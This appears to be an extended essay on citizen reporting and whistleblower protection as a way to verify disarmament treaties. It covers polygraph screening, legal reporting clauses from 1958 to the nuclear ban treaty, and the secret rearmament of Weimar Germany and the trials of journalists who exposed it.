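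Screening is harder because the examiner does not know what a person may be hiding and so has to ask general questions. Two employees who have committed the same minor breach may react differently because only one of them thinks a question covers it. The Council judged polygraphs too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Department of Energy nevertheless kept its screening programme, which its secretary called an effective part of counterintelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

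Supporters of the polygraph have since claimed accuracy of 90 percent or more for the comparison question technique, in which the examiner compares reactions to questions about the suspected act with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviewed the newer studies and found that the quality of research had changed little and that the Council's main conclusions still stood.

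Another kind of test looks for recognition instead of lying. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *David Lykken and the Polygraph*, Lykken, a psychologist, argued that no bodily response is unique to deception, but evidence supports using the polygraph to look for "guilty knowledge" of particular details. For instance, someone who has worked in a secret building may react more strongly to its real code name than to invented ones.

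This is closer to what the name "knowledge detection" suggests, but the examiner needs specific information to write the questions. Inspectors with a satellite picture of an unexplained building could ask about that building. Without such a lead, they would have to ask general questions, as in employee screening. The test is therefore better suited to following up a suspicion than to the job Orlansky described, in which inspectors would use interviews to learn where to look.

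### The chance of catching one liar

Orlansky argued that inspectors could tolerate a less accurate test than the police could, because they would be looking for leads and not convicting anyone. He thought lower accuracy would mainly mean questioning more people. A calculation with assumed numbers shows where this argument fails.

Suppose a treaty lists 2,000 people, 20 of whom know of a violation and would lie about it, and inspectors question 200 of the 2,000 at random. Suppose also that the test catches 75 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. Each interview then has a 1 percent chance of reaching someone who knows, and so a 0.75 percent chance of catching a liar. The chance of catching at least one liar is 1 − (1 − 0.0075)²⁰⁰, or about 78 percent. If training in countermeasures cuts the share of liars caught to 20 percent, that chance falls to about 33 percent.

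| Assumed situation | People questioned | Chance of catching at least one liar | Liars flagged, on average | Innocent people flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 know, test catches 75% of liars | 200 | 78% | 1.5 | 20 |
| 20 know, test catches 20% of liars | 200 | 33% | 0.4 | 20 |
| 20 know, test catches 20% of liars | 750 | 78% | 1.5 | 74 |
| No violation | 200 | None | 0 | 20 |

Questioning 750 people would restore the 78 percent chance, as Orlansky expected, but it would also produce 74 innocent suspects.

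False alarms are a problem even with the better test. The inspectors would flag about 21 people in the cheating country and about 20 in an honest one. Chance would often change either number by four or more, so the inspectors could not tell the two countries apart by counting suspects. They would have to investigate all 21 people to find the one or two who had lied, and would have about as much work in an honest country.

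Orlansky's answer was to treat reactions as significant only when several people showed them. This could work for a large violation. If 200 of the 2,000 people knew, the inspectors would flag about 33 people in a sample of 200, which is clearly more than 20. But if only 20 people knew, a sample of 200 would include two of them on average. The method is weakest against a small conspiracy, which is also the kind that volunteers are least likely to expose.

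Retesting the suspects would help only if the second result were independent of the first, and a nervous person might well fail twice. In another of Kubis's experiments, built around a supposed leak of classified information, examiners detected both of a subject's lies in 41 percent of cases. In the session that immediately followed, their accuracy fell to chance.

The assumed error rates are also optimistic. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 20 serious violators, took a test more accurate than it expected any polygraph to be in practice. If examiners set the test to catch 16 of the violators, they would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees, or 16 percent.

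### Interviews without a machine

Some of the benefits of a polygraph examination do not depend on what the machine measures. The military police recorded 438 admissions in interviews before the test and 479 during or immediately after it. Some people may have confessed early because they expected the machine to expose them. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produced more confessions than an inert machine that people believed was real. It expected polygraphs to elicit fewer confessions as evidence against them became known.

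Ordinary interviews make a conspiracy harder to run even if nobody fears the lie detector. Inspectors can separately ask an engineer, her manager and a supplier what a building is for, who works there and when the equipment arrived. The answers have to agree with one another and with anything inspectors can check, such as electricity bills or travel records. A government can rehearse 20 people fairly easily. It is harder to prepare the drivers, clerks and suppliers who know only fragments, because asking them to lie reveals that there is something to hide.

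An interview also lets a willing insider speak to an inspector in private. A scientist who would never risk posting a letter might answer truthfully there, and being called at random would not by itself draw suspicion. If 5 of the 20 people who know about a violation would talk under these conditions, a random sample of 200 from the list of 2,000 would include at least one of them about 41 percent of the time. Three yearly samples would raise the chance to about 79 percent, if the violation lasted that long and the five remained willing. International inspectors later sought interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists, and some proposals for AI agreements include interviews with developers' staff.

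The interview room has to be private, with no government official present and no hidden microphone. Inspectors would also need to keep every interview about the same length, so that a long conversation did not reveal who had talked. But the government would still know which of the people it had trusted with the secret had been interviewed. If inspectors went straight from the interviews to the hidden site, the government might have only two suspects. Inspectors could protect the informant by waiting or by visiting several other places first, but either would give the government more time to move the evidence.

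## Drafting a legal duty to report, from 1958 to the nuclear ban treaty

An engineer could go to prison for talking to an inspector, even in a private interview. Portnoy noted that both the United States and the Soviet Union severely punished people for disclosing national security information, and a promise from an inspectorate would not have changed those laws. Supporters of citizen reporting therefore wanted the disarmament treaty itself to make disclosure legal, or even compulsory. In 1946 the physicist Leo Szilard, who first had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, had proposed that scientists should be "the chief guardians of the arrangement", a phrase quoted in Philippe and Mian's *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*. From 1958, lawyers and scientists tried to turn this idea into law.

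### The clauses of 1958 to 1961

The American lawyer Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, wrote two clauses on reporting for *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), their plan for a revised United Nations Charter. Rotblat quotes them from the second edition (1960). Under the first clause, anyone with any information about a violation would have to report all of it immediately to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and giving them and their families asylum. The second clause forbade every nation to penalise a person or organisation, directly or indirectly, for supplying such information.

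The duty was broad, applying to generals and cleaners alike with no exception for state secrets, but the protection was narrower. Someone who reported a secret factory in good faith, only for it to turn out to be legal, would have disclosed a secret without revealing a violation, and a prosecutor could argue that the clause did not cover him. Most informants see only part of a project, so many would run this risk.

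Lewis Bohn proposed that every participating government should make it a crime to break the agreement or to withhold information about a violation from the inspectorate. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failure to do so would count as a major violation. This last requirement is useful because any foreign embassy can easily check whether a government is meeting it, even if that government could hide a missile factory.

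Punishing silence has a serious drawback, however. An engineer who works on a secret project for a year before deciding to report it has already broken Bohn's law for a year. The law gives her a strong reason to report on the first day, but after that it gives her a reason to keep quiet. In a 1964 study for the US arms control agency, Roger Fisher worried about a similar effect on officials. According to Partan's *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law* (1965), Fisher thought that officials who feared punishment for breaking an arms limit would hide any activity that might be close to it. He preferred to punish them only if they refused to obey a tribunal that had ruled against them.

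Szilard relied on money, suggesting in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a book of stories, that informants receive a tax-free award of one million dollars (more than ten million today). The accused government would pay the award and get it back if the information proved invalid. The informant could walk into an office of the inspectorate with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Bringing his family would stop the government from threatening them. But the police could watch the office door, and the inspectorate would have to collect a million dollars from a government that denied any wrongdoing.

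### Khrushchev's promise and the official drafts

In September 1960, Khrushchev promised to sign an agreement on citizen reporting. He was answering a scientist who had described a system in which every country would educate its people to detect violations, and he gave his "solemn" assurance on behalf of the Soviet government.

Two years later both superpowers published plans for general and complete disarmament, but neither adopted the system that Khrushchev had accepted. Partan found that both plans relied on each country's own law to bind individuals. The American outline would have required each state to pass laws that imposed obligations on its people and penalised violations. The Soviet draft required states to make it a crime for individuals or organisations to try to rebuild nuclear weapons. Such laws could stop a private bomb-maker, but if a government was cheating, it would be in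 charge of enforcing them against its own programme.

The legal scholar Louis Henkin had pointed out this weakness in 1958. He expected a government to prosecute people who broke an arms agreement for private reasons, but not people who broke it with official approval. To avoid this problem, Clark and Sohn proposed United Nations regional courts, an attorney-general and a civil police force in a later draft treaty, and let the new organisation decide which acts or omissions individuals would answer for. This would have allowed an international court to punish people for failing to report violations, but it would also have required states to give up far more power than either superpower was offering.

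### Portnoy's plan for multiple warheads

In his 1971 article, Portnoy suggested that inspection by the people could begin with just one weapon, the missile whose several warheads can each strike a different target. Such missiles let a country attack more targets without adding launchers, which could make a surprise attack on the other side's missiles look more promising. Satellites could not count the warheads, so Portnoy wanted the public in both countries to report any such missiles their government deployed.

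He proposed a ban on both testing and deploying these missiles. Satellites and other national technical means would verify the test ban. That ban would be the main assurance of Soviet compliance, because without more tests the Soviet Union could not be confident enough in the missiles to deploy them. The main assurance of American compliance would be the country's open political system, where deployment would show up in congressional debates, budget requests and contracts. Citizen reporting would supplement both assurances.

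The system would use the existing US–Soviet arms talks and the postal service. Newspapers in both countries would periodically publish the agreement, and a small subcommittee of the talks would encourage people to report violations, although either government could veto the subcommittee's messages. Each side would test the postal service by planting letters in the other's country. Staff borrowed from the UN Secretary-General would receive and sort the reports, then forward those about one country to the other. The government receiving them would compare them with its own intelligence and drop any that looked unfounded. If a report still seemed serious, that government would confront the accused government, which could explain itself, supply documents or, if necessary, allow an inspection. Sanctions could follow if the accused government neither cleared itself nor corrected the violation.

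Portnoy took the European Commission on Human Rights as evidence that an international body could handle a large number of complaints. By his count, roughly 4,600 applications had led to only about 18 cases for the Committee of Ministers or the European Court of Human Rights. The Commission had dismissed about 95 percent of the applications at the first step and rejected another 150 or so after hearing from the accused government.

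These figures show that a commission can get through thousands of complaints, but not that it keeps the right ones. A commission that wrongly rejects a human rights complaint does an injustice to one person, but rejecting the only true report of a secret weapon could defeat the purpose of the treaty. Portnoy's filter is also weakest for the reports his plan most needs. He wanted citizen reports because satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but the rival would judge those reports partly with satellite pictures. Unless it also had spies near the missiles, it might have nothing to check a missile crew's truthful letter against.

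Portnoy considered the political objections that letters might disclose lawful military secrets to the rival and that the rival might demand inspections in order to spy. He replied that both governments would want an agreement they had freely signed to last, so neither would make unreasonable demands. He admitted that international politics does not reliably follow this logic, which is why he wanted the parties to rely on the method only lightly at first. But he did not address the consequences for the informant. A Soviet officer who wrote to the inspectorate would know that his letter was going to American intelligence, and his own government could easily call that spying. The agreements the two countries signed in 1972 did not ban multiple warheads, and the plan remained untried.

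### Rotblat's case for going to zero

Rotblat thought a complete ban on nuclear weapons would need citizen reporting, which Portnoy had treated as a useful addition to satellites. Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He believed the technology of the early 1990s could already verify cuts down to a few percent of existing arsenals. He wrote that states generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective for other kinds of weapon. But abolishing nuclear weapons requires an error very close to zero, because a state that keeps even a few could threaten every state that has none.

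Hidden warheads matter more under a ban than under a limit. If two countries may each keep 500 warheads and one hides another 10, its arsenal is 2 percent larger than the other's. If both have promised to keep none, a country that hides 10 is the only one of the two with nuclear weapons. Inspectors who accounted for 95 percent of an old arsenal of 10,000 warheads would leave 500 unexplained, far too many for a ban.

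Rotblat expected citizens to close this gap. A secret arsenal needs specialists and complex facilities, and he thought the fear of nuclear war would make people do their utmost to expose one. His argument, like Melman's, is stronger for new production than for weapons that a government keeps from its old arsenal, since a few hidden warheads need guards and some maintenance but no factory.

He wanted reporting to be both a right and a civic duty, written into the treaty and into the national law of every party. He proposed testing whether states would accept such a clause by putting one into every new treaty. He cited Evan's 1958 poll as evidence that people would use such a clause, but thought the poll should be repeated, especially in the former Soviet Union and in countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

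He accepted the general view that citizen reporting was likely to be ineffective under a dictatorship, but thought a nearly universal treaty would improve its chances. A ruler such as Saddam Hussein of Iraq could refuse to join, but other states would then assume he wanted the bomb and impose sanctions and import controls. If he joined, he would have to accept monitoring offices inside the country where citizens could report. This arrangement gives outsiders a useful test of a government's intentions, but it does much less for an Iraqi engineer, who would still have to reach the office unseen and then survive the investigation.

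Rotblat also wanted scientists and engineers to form watchdog organisations that would look for signs of secret work without waiting for a confession. These organisations would keep a register of specialists and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also watch for university projects with no clear justification, the recruitment of more young scientists than a project needed, and large purchases of certain equipment. Closing or converting weapons laboratories would help, because scientists would then have fewer legitimate reasons for secrecy.

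A register of this kind could reveal a pattern that no single colleague would notice. If 30 specialists in the same narrow field stop publishing within a year, the reason should be investigated. One physicist's silence is weak evidence, because scientists also stop publishing when they fall ill, become managers or join a company that keeps its research private. The register is therefore better at finding large new programmes than small ones, and a state could weaken it by telling its weapons scientists to keep publishing old or unimportant results.

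### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The most detailed version of the duty is in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that no country has signed. An international group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts wrote it, and Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations in 1997. The revised text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives of Costa Rica* (2008), which Malaysia co-signed. The two governments presented the convention as a tool for discussion and did not expect a real treaty to copy it exactly.

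Its Article VII requires people to report any violation to a new international agency. This duty "takes precedence over" any obligation of silence under national security law or an employment contract. Most of the differences from Clark and Sohn's clauses are improvements.

| Question | Clark and Sohn | Model Nuclear Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Does the duty override secrecy laws? | Implied by the ban on penalties | Yes, and employment contracts too |
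| Does the protection cover an honest mistake? | Unclear | Yes, it covers suspected violations |
| What happens if an employer or court punishes the informant? | No nation may penalise informants | Employers may not discriminate, and the informant can appeal to the agency |
| Who can receive asylum? | Informants and their families | Informants in danger, in any other member state |
| Is there a reward? | The General Assembly must make rules for rewards | The agency may pay one, but the drafters disagreed |
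| Can a participant confess and avoid punishment? | Not covered | Possibly, if the agency does not already know |

The possibility of avoiding punishment addresses the problem in Bohn's proposal by giving an engineer who has already helped with a violation a reason to come forward, and to do so before one of her colleagues does. However, the agency only "may" exempt her, after considering how serious the violation was and whether it can still be reversed, and she has to confess before she knows its decision. A guaranteed exemption for junior staff would give them more reason to speak, but it would also let some guilty people go free.

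The article on informants does not expressly cover the informant's family, whom Clark and Sohn had included, as had Szilard. An informant who receives asylum may leave behind a husband or parents whom the government can punish. The article also does not explain how an informant should contact the agency. Its immunity from arrest covers information given to the agency or to a national authority, so it would not protect someone who went to a newspaper after neither had responded.

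Square brackets in the text mark wording that some of the drafters did not accept, or alternatives to it. They surround the reward for informants, the requirement that an informant act "in good faith", and the promise to keep information confidential until someone is charged. The drafters disagreed on these points even though they supported a nuclear weapons convention.

### The treaties in force

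None of the main treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons requires citizens to report violations to an international body or protects those who do.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places its obligations on states, which accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare their weapons, open them to inspection and destroy them. States must also use criminal law to apply its prohibitions to people under their jurisdiction, but the convention contains no duty to report and no immunity for informants. Its inspectors may interview staff at a site, but only with representatives of the inspected government present, so a frightened employee has little chance to speak freely.

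The best opportunity to change this came in 2017, when states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty. A UN working group had already listed citizen reporting as a possible way to verify nuclear disarmament. Between the two rounds of talks, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, asked the negotiators to include a "Rotblat clause" that would oblige all citizens to report prohibited activities and protect those who did. They thought the clause would be especially useful against secret research, which is hard to detect by technical methods.

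The negotiators did not agree to the clause, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). States adopted the treaty without it on 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to 1 with one abstention (Sanders-Zakre, *Banning the Bomb*, 2017). The preamble cites "the dictates of public conscience" (Centre for International Law, *2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017), but the treaty gives no legal protection to people who report violations out of conscience. Article 5 requires each state to prevent and suppress forbidden activities by people under its jurisdiction, with criminal penalties where appropriate. This article is much closer to the American outline of 1962 than to Clark and Sohn's proposal.

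The treaty still allows countries to put a Rotblat clause in national law. Philippe and Mian propose that a country giving up its nuclear weapons should create a public right to know, a duty to report and protection for whistleblowers. One country can do this without waiting for the others, and its former weapons scientists would be well placed to use the law. But a parliament that passes such a law can repeal it, perhaps just when the government wants to start cheating. Repeal would be public, though, so other states could treat it as a warning. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so the proposal has not yet been tested in a nuclear-armed state.

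### Treason and sovereignty

A clause that overrides secrecy laws gives an informant a good defence in court, but the judge and prosecutor work for the state she has accused. Henkin doubted that a government would punish people for carrying out its secret policy, and such a government may well punish the person who exposed it. It can also charge her with an unrelated offence or quietly keep her from working again. Portnoy conceded that no legal change could remove the fear of informal reprisals and social ostracism, but replied that suppressing informants would itself be evidence of a violation and that the inspectorate could make spot checks for such suppression. This might deter a government that still cared about its reputation, but it would come too late to help an informant already in prison.

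Partan had a better answer, although he was writing about how to punish violators rather than about informants. He thought that ministers, legislators and judges may disagree about whether to break a treaty, and that a law already in force can help those who want to comply. He also thought that dissenters usually find it easier to block an action than to make a government act. This helps a reporting clause, because a judge who acquits an informant or an official who refuses to arrest her only has to block an action. The clause is therefore most useful in a divided state with independent courts, and least useful under a dictator who controls the courts.

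Critics in Portnoy's time also argued that no major power would let its citizens decide when to be disloyal. Portnoy answered that satellites had already made much military secrecy obsolete. He added that information needed to flow in only one direction, from the people to the inspectorate, so each government could veto messages coming the other way. The veto might make the system easier to accept, but a government that had begun to cheat could use it to stop the inspectorate from reminding people of their duty.

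Rotblat argued that every treaty gives up some sovereignty, and that a reporting law would only support a promise the government had already made. He pointed to Britain, whose Parliament had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. Britain's example shows that an old and independent-minded parliament can accept a higher law for decades, but Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 shows that a state can also take the power back. A state could likewise leave a disarmament treaty that had a withdrawal clause, and an informant protected by law one year might be considered a traitor the next.

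### Rewards and anonymous reports

Supporters of rewards thought they would encourage people to carry out a dangerous duty. Rotblat accepted that money might sometimes help, but he thought that people should report out of moral obligation and that payments could encourage false reports. He was willing to cover an informant's expenses.

The danger of false reports depends largely on when the inspectorate pays. If it pays as soon as someone makes an accusation, as Szilard's refundable award seems to imply, a liar can take the money and disappear. If it pays only after inspectors confirm the violation, a liar earns nothing without fooling the inspectors too. But confirmation may take years, and an informant who has lost her job needs money immediately. An inspectorate could pay modest living costs from the start and a large reward after confirmation. This would reduce the problem, though some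 people would still lie to get the living costs or a new country to live in.

A government might also submit false reports to discredit the inspectorate, even if no reward were offered. Rotblat suggested ignoring anonymous reports, investigating each informant's good faith before acting, and possibly punishing deliberate lies.

These precautions would make hoaxes harder but also endanger honest informants. Checking an engineer's good faith may mean asking questions about her in her own country, where the police could notice. A penalty for lying could frighten someone who is only fairly sure of what she saw, unless the inspectorate had to prove that she knew her report was false.

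Ibrahim (2013), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, took the opposite view on anonymity and wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to create ways for citizens and people in the nuclear industry to report safely and anonymously. Bohn had earlier suggested telephone offices for anonymous calls. The case for such channels is strong because a report can be useful even when nobody knows who sent it. Inspectors can do very little with an unsigned letter that says only that the government is building a bomb, but if the letter gives the location of a building and the serial numbers of its machines, they can check those details against satellite pictures and trade records. Rotblat's rule would exclude both letters. It would make more sense to treat anonymous reports as leads and require other evidence before accusing a government.

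### Loyalty and informing on colleagues

Rotblat knew that many decent people would find reporting distasteful even if it were legal. Children do not tell on their brothers and sisters, and trade unionists may shun a member who exposes unfair practices. He noted that bullies exploit such codes of silence. He wanted people to be loyal to mankind as well as to family, profession and country. He argued that people accept larger groups because they provide greater security, so loyalty to the larger group takes precedence. Since nuclear war threatens everyone, he believed loyalty to mankind should now come first. He thought that scientists, who already work across borders, could lead the way.

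This argument has a timing problem. If people give their loyalty to a larger group because it keeps them safe, they will need to see the treaty protect them before they put it above their country, which could take many years. But a government is most likely to hide old warheads at the beginning, when the treaty has not yet protected anyone and the new loyalty is weakest.

Rotblat's examples also show how hard it can be to tell loyalty to mankind from loyalty to another state. His list of people who had suffered for putting humanity above national law included Andrei Sakharov, whom the Soviet Union sent into internal exile, Mordechai Vanunu, whom Israel imprisoned, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Sakharov criticised his own government in public, but the Rosenberg case concerned secret help to a rival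 power. An impartial inspectorate would make the distinction clearer, because an informant would report to a body that served all the parties, including her own country. Portnoy's plan would make it less clear, because the informant's letter would go to the rival state.

A duty to watch colleagues could also do harm when nobody is cheating. Rotblat thought a register of scientists could work without anyone appearing to spy on colleagues, but the people on it might disagree. A researcher who changed jobs for family reasons could come under suspicion, and someone with a grudge could present a false accusation as obedience to the law. Suspicion may also fall unevenly. Al-Sayed and colleagues observe that the organisations now monitoring nuclear programmes from public data are mostly in the United States and Western Europe, and tend to look at countries their own governments already distrust.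 A watchdog body with the same habit would spend its time on foreign scientists and miss laboratories in its own country. Al-Sayed and colleagues argue that citizens should hold their own governments to account, and that monitoring without this purpose may spread distrust between countries.

Much of this harm comes from making reporting compulsory. A protected right to report would already help an insider who wanted to speak, though a duty would also let her tell her colleagues and the court that the law left her no choice. But a duty also lets prosecutors decide who should have spoken, and a repressive government could use that power against people it already disliked. The case for a duty is stronger if it covers only violations that people know of through their own work, and not suspicions about colleagues. Clark and Sohn, Bohn and the drafters of the model convention all wrote the duty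 without that limit.

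## Weimar Germany and Israel: democracies that imprisoned people who disclosed secret weapons work

Clark, Sohn and Rotblat wanted legal protection for people who disclose secret weapons work. Without it, such people have been subject to ordinary secrecy law. People who published true information about secret weapons in Germany in the 1920s and Israel in the 1980s went to prison for it, although both countries were democracies where the press could criticise the government and defendants had lawyers. Foreign governments could read the disclosures but did not make either country stop the work.

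### Allied inspectors and German informers

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing the First World War. The treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, chemical weapons and military aircraft. An Allied commission could inspect any place in the country at any time. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927, by about 400 officers with a support staff of 1,000.

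The commission also paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of the hidden weapons, capped at 10,000 marks, but only if inspectors found them. It claimed that 20 million denunciations had given it nearly perfect information. That number is not believable for a country of little more than 60 million people.

People who informed on illegal weapons could be killed for it. Radio 1190's *In Vehmic Courts, 100 Years of Fascist Violence* describes the murder of Maria Sandmayer, who had worked on a Bavarian estate where the owner kept more than 80 rifles in a closet and cannons in a granary. In September 1920, hoping for a reward, she went into a printing shop and asked where she could report illegal weapons. The people there sent her to a leader of the civil defence, one of the armed organisations that the Allies were trying to disarm. Within two weeks she was murdered, and her killers left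 a note accusing her of betraying her country. She had seen the weapons and was willing to report them, but she did not know whom she could safely tell.

The statistician Emil Gumbel documented killings of this kind. He counted 354 political murders by the German right between the armistice of 1918 and June 1922. Time's *Die Feme* attributes all 354 to the Feme, secret nationalist courts that protected hidden arms, but Gumbel's count covered right-wing political murder in general. Gumbel also wrote about the illegal armed groups. He lost his post at Heidelberg University in 1932, went into exile and later taught at Columbia, where he wrote the chapter on Germany for Melman's study.

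Gumbel concluded that extensive secret arms production is impossible unless the government, or part of it, is complicit. Melman drew on Gumbel's chapter to describe how the Germans hid their weapons. Some factories made arms alongside ordinary goods, and some workers hid components in hollow walls. Others stored weapons in freight that they kept moving between stations. Railway clerks and factory hands must have noticed some of this, but many Germans regarded helping the inspectors as betrayal. An essay excerpted in RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) traces public support for the rearmament to resentment of limits that applied only to Germany, and to the poverty that followed the great inflation. But part of the population opposed the rearmament, and most of the public disclosures came from pacifists, socialists and communists.

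### The disclosures of December 1926

The inspectors had no rights in the Soviet Union, so the army moved some of its forbidden work there. Tanner lists tank and artillery work at Kazan, poison gas experiments at Saratov and pilot training at Lipetsk. The aircraft company Junkers also built planes in the Soviet Union. Speidel (1953) describes a cover company with offices in Berlin and Moscow, through which the army helped build up Soviet arms factories and obtained artillery shells it could not make in Germany. The generals did not tell their own government how far the cooperation went.

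On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published an article by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt. According to McDonough (2024), Voigt had obtained details of the Junkers agreement and discovered plans for plants in the Soviet Union that would make poison gas for both countries. He also reported that a Soviet ship carrying munitions had sunk in the Baltic. Tanner attributes the leak to German Social Democrats. The main evidence was not new. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a left-wing text of the time, notes that a Junkers memorandum on the subject had been available for nine months. According to the German press report *Die Sowjetgranaten*, the German communist newspaper nevertheless called the story untrue. The communists hated the German army, but they had a reason to help keep its secret because they were defending the Soviet Union.

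On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, repeated the main accusations in the Reichstag, the German parliament. He added that the army was evading its limit of 100,000 men, according to the chronology *December 1926*. Members shouted "knave" and "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out, as Press Association's *German Politics* reported the same day. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to respond to the details. Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926) reports that the Reichstag then passed a vote of no confidence and the government resigned.

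After the disclosure, a parliamentary majority brought down the government, but the rearmament went on, and the next cabinets gave it more support. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, describes how Marx's new cabinet began to turn the army's illegal programme into a state programme, and how a later cabinet led by Scheidemann's own party continued it. Melman had thought that public backing for reporting, on the scale Evan found in his poll, could have frustrated German rearmament. The events of 1926 count against him, because the programme survived both the disclosure and the fall of the government.

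### Why the Allies did not act

On 24 November 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that several points of German disarmament were still outstanding (Hansard, 1926). Within days of Voigt's article, the Allies nevertheless agreed to withdraw the inspection commission. Its mandate ended on 1 February 1927, and they took no action over the secret work, although the Soviet Union had by then confirmed the allegations.

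The Allies had not always been so passive. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the Germans visibly sped up their disarmament. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, German resistance stopped the inspections for almost two years. Britain had long opposed the use of force, which it saw as a French attempt to cripple Germany. When inspections resumed, inspectors made more than 2,000 visits and found that Germany had complied in 95 percent of cases. The Allies thought the remaining 5 percent serious enough to delay the withdrawal of their troops from the Rhineland.

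In the Locarno Pact of December 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, and in September 1926 it joined the League of Nations. Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the commission, later claimed that the Allies had withdrawn the commission in exchange for the pact, despite known violations. Tanner adds that by 1926 the Allies feared a German-Soviet alliance more than the violations. Punishing Germany for working with the Soviets might have pushed the two countries closer together.

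Foreign governments also learned less from the disclosures than the public did. The Spectator (1926) remarked that Scheidemann's revelations surprised Germans, although British newspapers had been printing such facts for months. Tscheu found that the German Foreign Office worried little that Allied governments would learn of the rearmament, because they already knew about most of it and to some extent tolerated it. The diplomats worried that voters in France and Belgium would press their governments to be harsher. The pacifist press had real power to cause such pressure, which explains why the Foreign Office disliked it. In 1926, though, foreign voters did not force the Allies to keep the inspectors in Germany.

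### Treason by newspaper

Scheidemann could not be prosecuted for his speech because he was a member of parliament, but journalists had no such protection. One German law punished the publication of secrets whose disclosure harmed "the good of the Reich", and another, from 1914, punished the betrayal of military secrets. In 1922 the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, tried to limit the first law. He thought reporting a hidden arms store was not treason by itself, because the government could reply that it was trying to find such stores. In his view, it became treason if the report implied that the authorities favoured or tolerated the violation.

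This rule protected people who reported private violations but threatened those who reported official ones. Because Gumbel found that officials were complicit, an inspectorate would most need to protect people who report official violations.

The supreme court went further in 1923, during the occupation of the Ruhr, when it sentenced the journalist Walter Oehme to a year in prison for reports about secret recruitment and a planned border force. The judges held that the Treaty of Versailles bound the German state but not individual Germans, so a citizen could not use it as a defence. Later disarmament plans placed the duty to report violations on individuals, which was meant to close this gap.

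Whether a report was true made little difference to whether its writer was convicted. In 1925, after eighty soldiers drowned when an army ferry sank, Berthold Jacob wrote that many of the dead were illegal short-term volunteers. The investigation files suggest that he had relied on hearsay and was wrong. The court convicted him and his editor, Friedrich Küster, in 1928, arguing that even false reports could give the Allies material for accusations. It also blamed the two men for not going to the authorities before they published. Their lawyers replied that the army ministry never responded to such reports. The court sentenced each man to nine months, but an amnesty spared them from serving the time.

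Historians have disagreed about how much these trials frightened people. Many cited Gumbel's contemporary count of treason proceedings as evidence of mass persecution. Tscheu objects that prosecutors had to open a case whenever anyone complained, and that the supreme court convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, mostly involving communists. The Foreign Office had many investigations dropped because a trial would suggest that Germany had something to hide. Convicted journalists could keep writing in prison, and Jacob said before his trial that he was unconcerned. Tscheu concludes that the convictions had no lasting deterrent effect.

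Her evidence is convincing for committed journalists, who had the support of newspapers and lawyers, but weaker for the mechanics, clerks and soldiers who could have supplied the facts. Courts punished other kinds of treason much more severely, with up to fifteen years in a harsh prison, and an unknown mechanic could not expect the Foreign Office to intervene for him.

### The Weltbühne trial

On 12 March 1929 the weekly magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article on German aviation that Walter Kreiser had written under a pseudonym. BGH (1992), a decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes its contents. Kreiser wrote that a coastal flying department of the airline Lufthansa was a disguised navy unit. After a member of parliament asked about a similar army unit, "Department M", it had moved across a Berlin airfield and taken the name of an aircraft company's test department.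 Each unit had thirty to forty aircraft, some of which were not always in Germany.

Prosecutors charged Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky. The Foreign Office delayed the trial and at first refused to send an expert witness, but its influence had declined since Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann died in 1929. In November 1931 the supreme court sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison. Evening Star's *State Secrets* (1931) reports that the terms of the judgment could not be published because everyone present had sworn to keep them secret.

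The court accepted that Kreiser's main facts were true because an army expert had confirmed them under oath. Some had already appeared in the minutes of a parliamentary committee in 1928, so the judges based the conviction on the details that had not. They held that a citizen who wanted the law obeyed could turn only to German authorities, never to a foreign government. Yet building military aircraft had been a crime in Germany since 1926, with a maximum penalty of three months, and Ossietzky was sentenced to 18 months for publishing evidence of it.

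The verdict drew attention to the article, as the Foreign Office had feared. Tscheu quotes the *New York Evening Post*, which observed that the court had in effect confirmed the accusation just before the disarmament conference of 1932. Kreiser fled to France and published an account of the secret trial. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty in December. The Nazis arrested him two months later and held him in concentration camps. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment.

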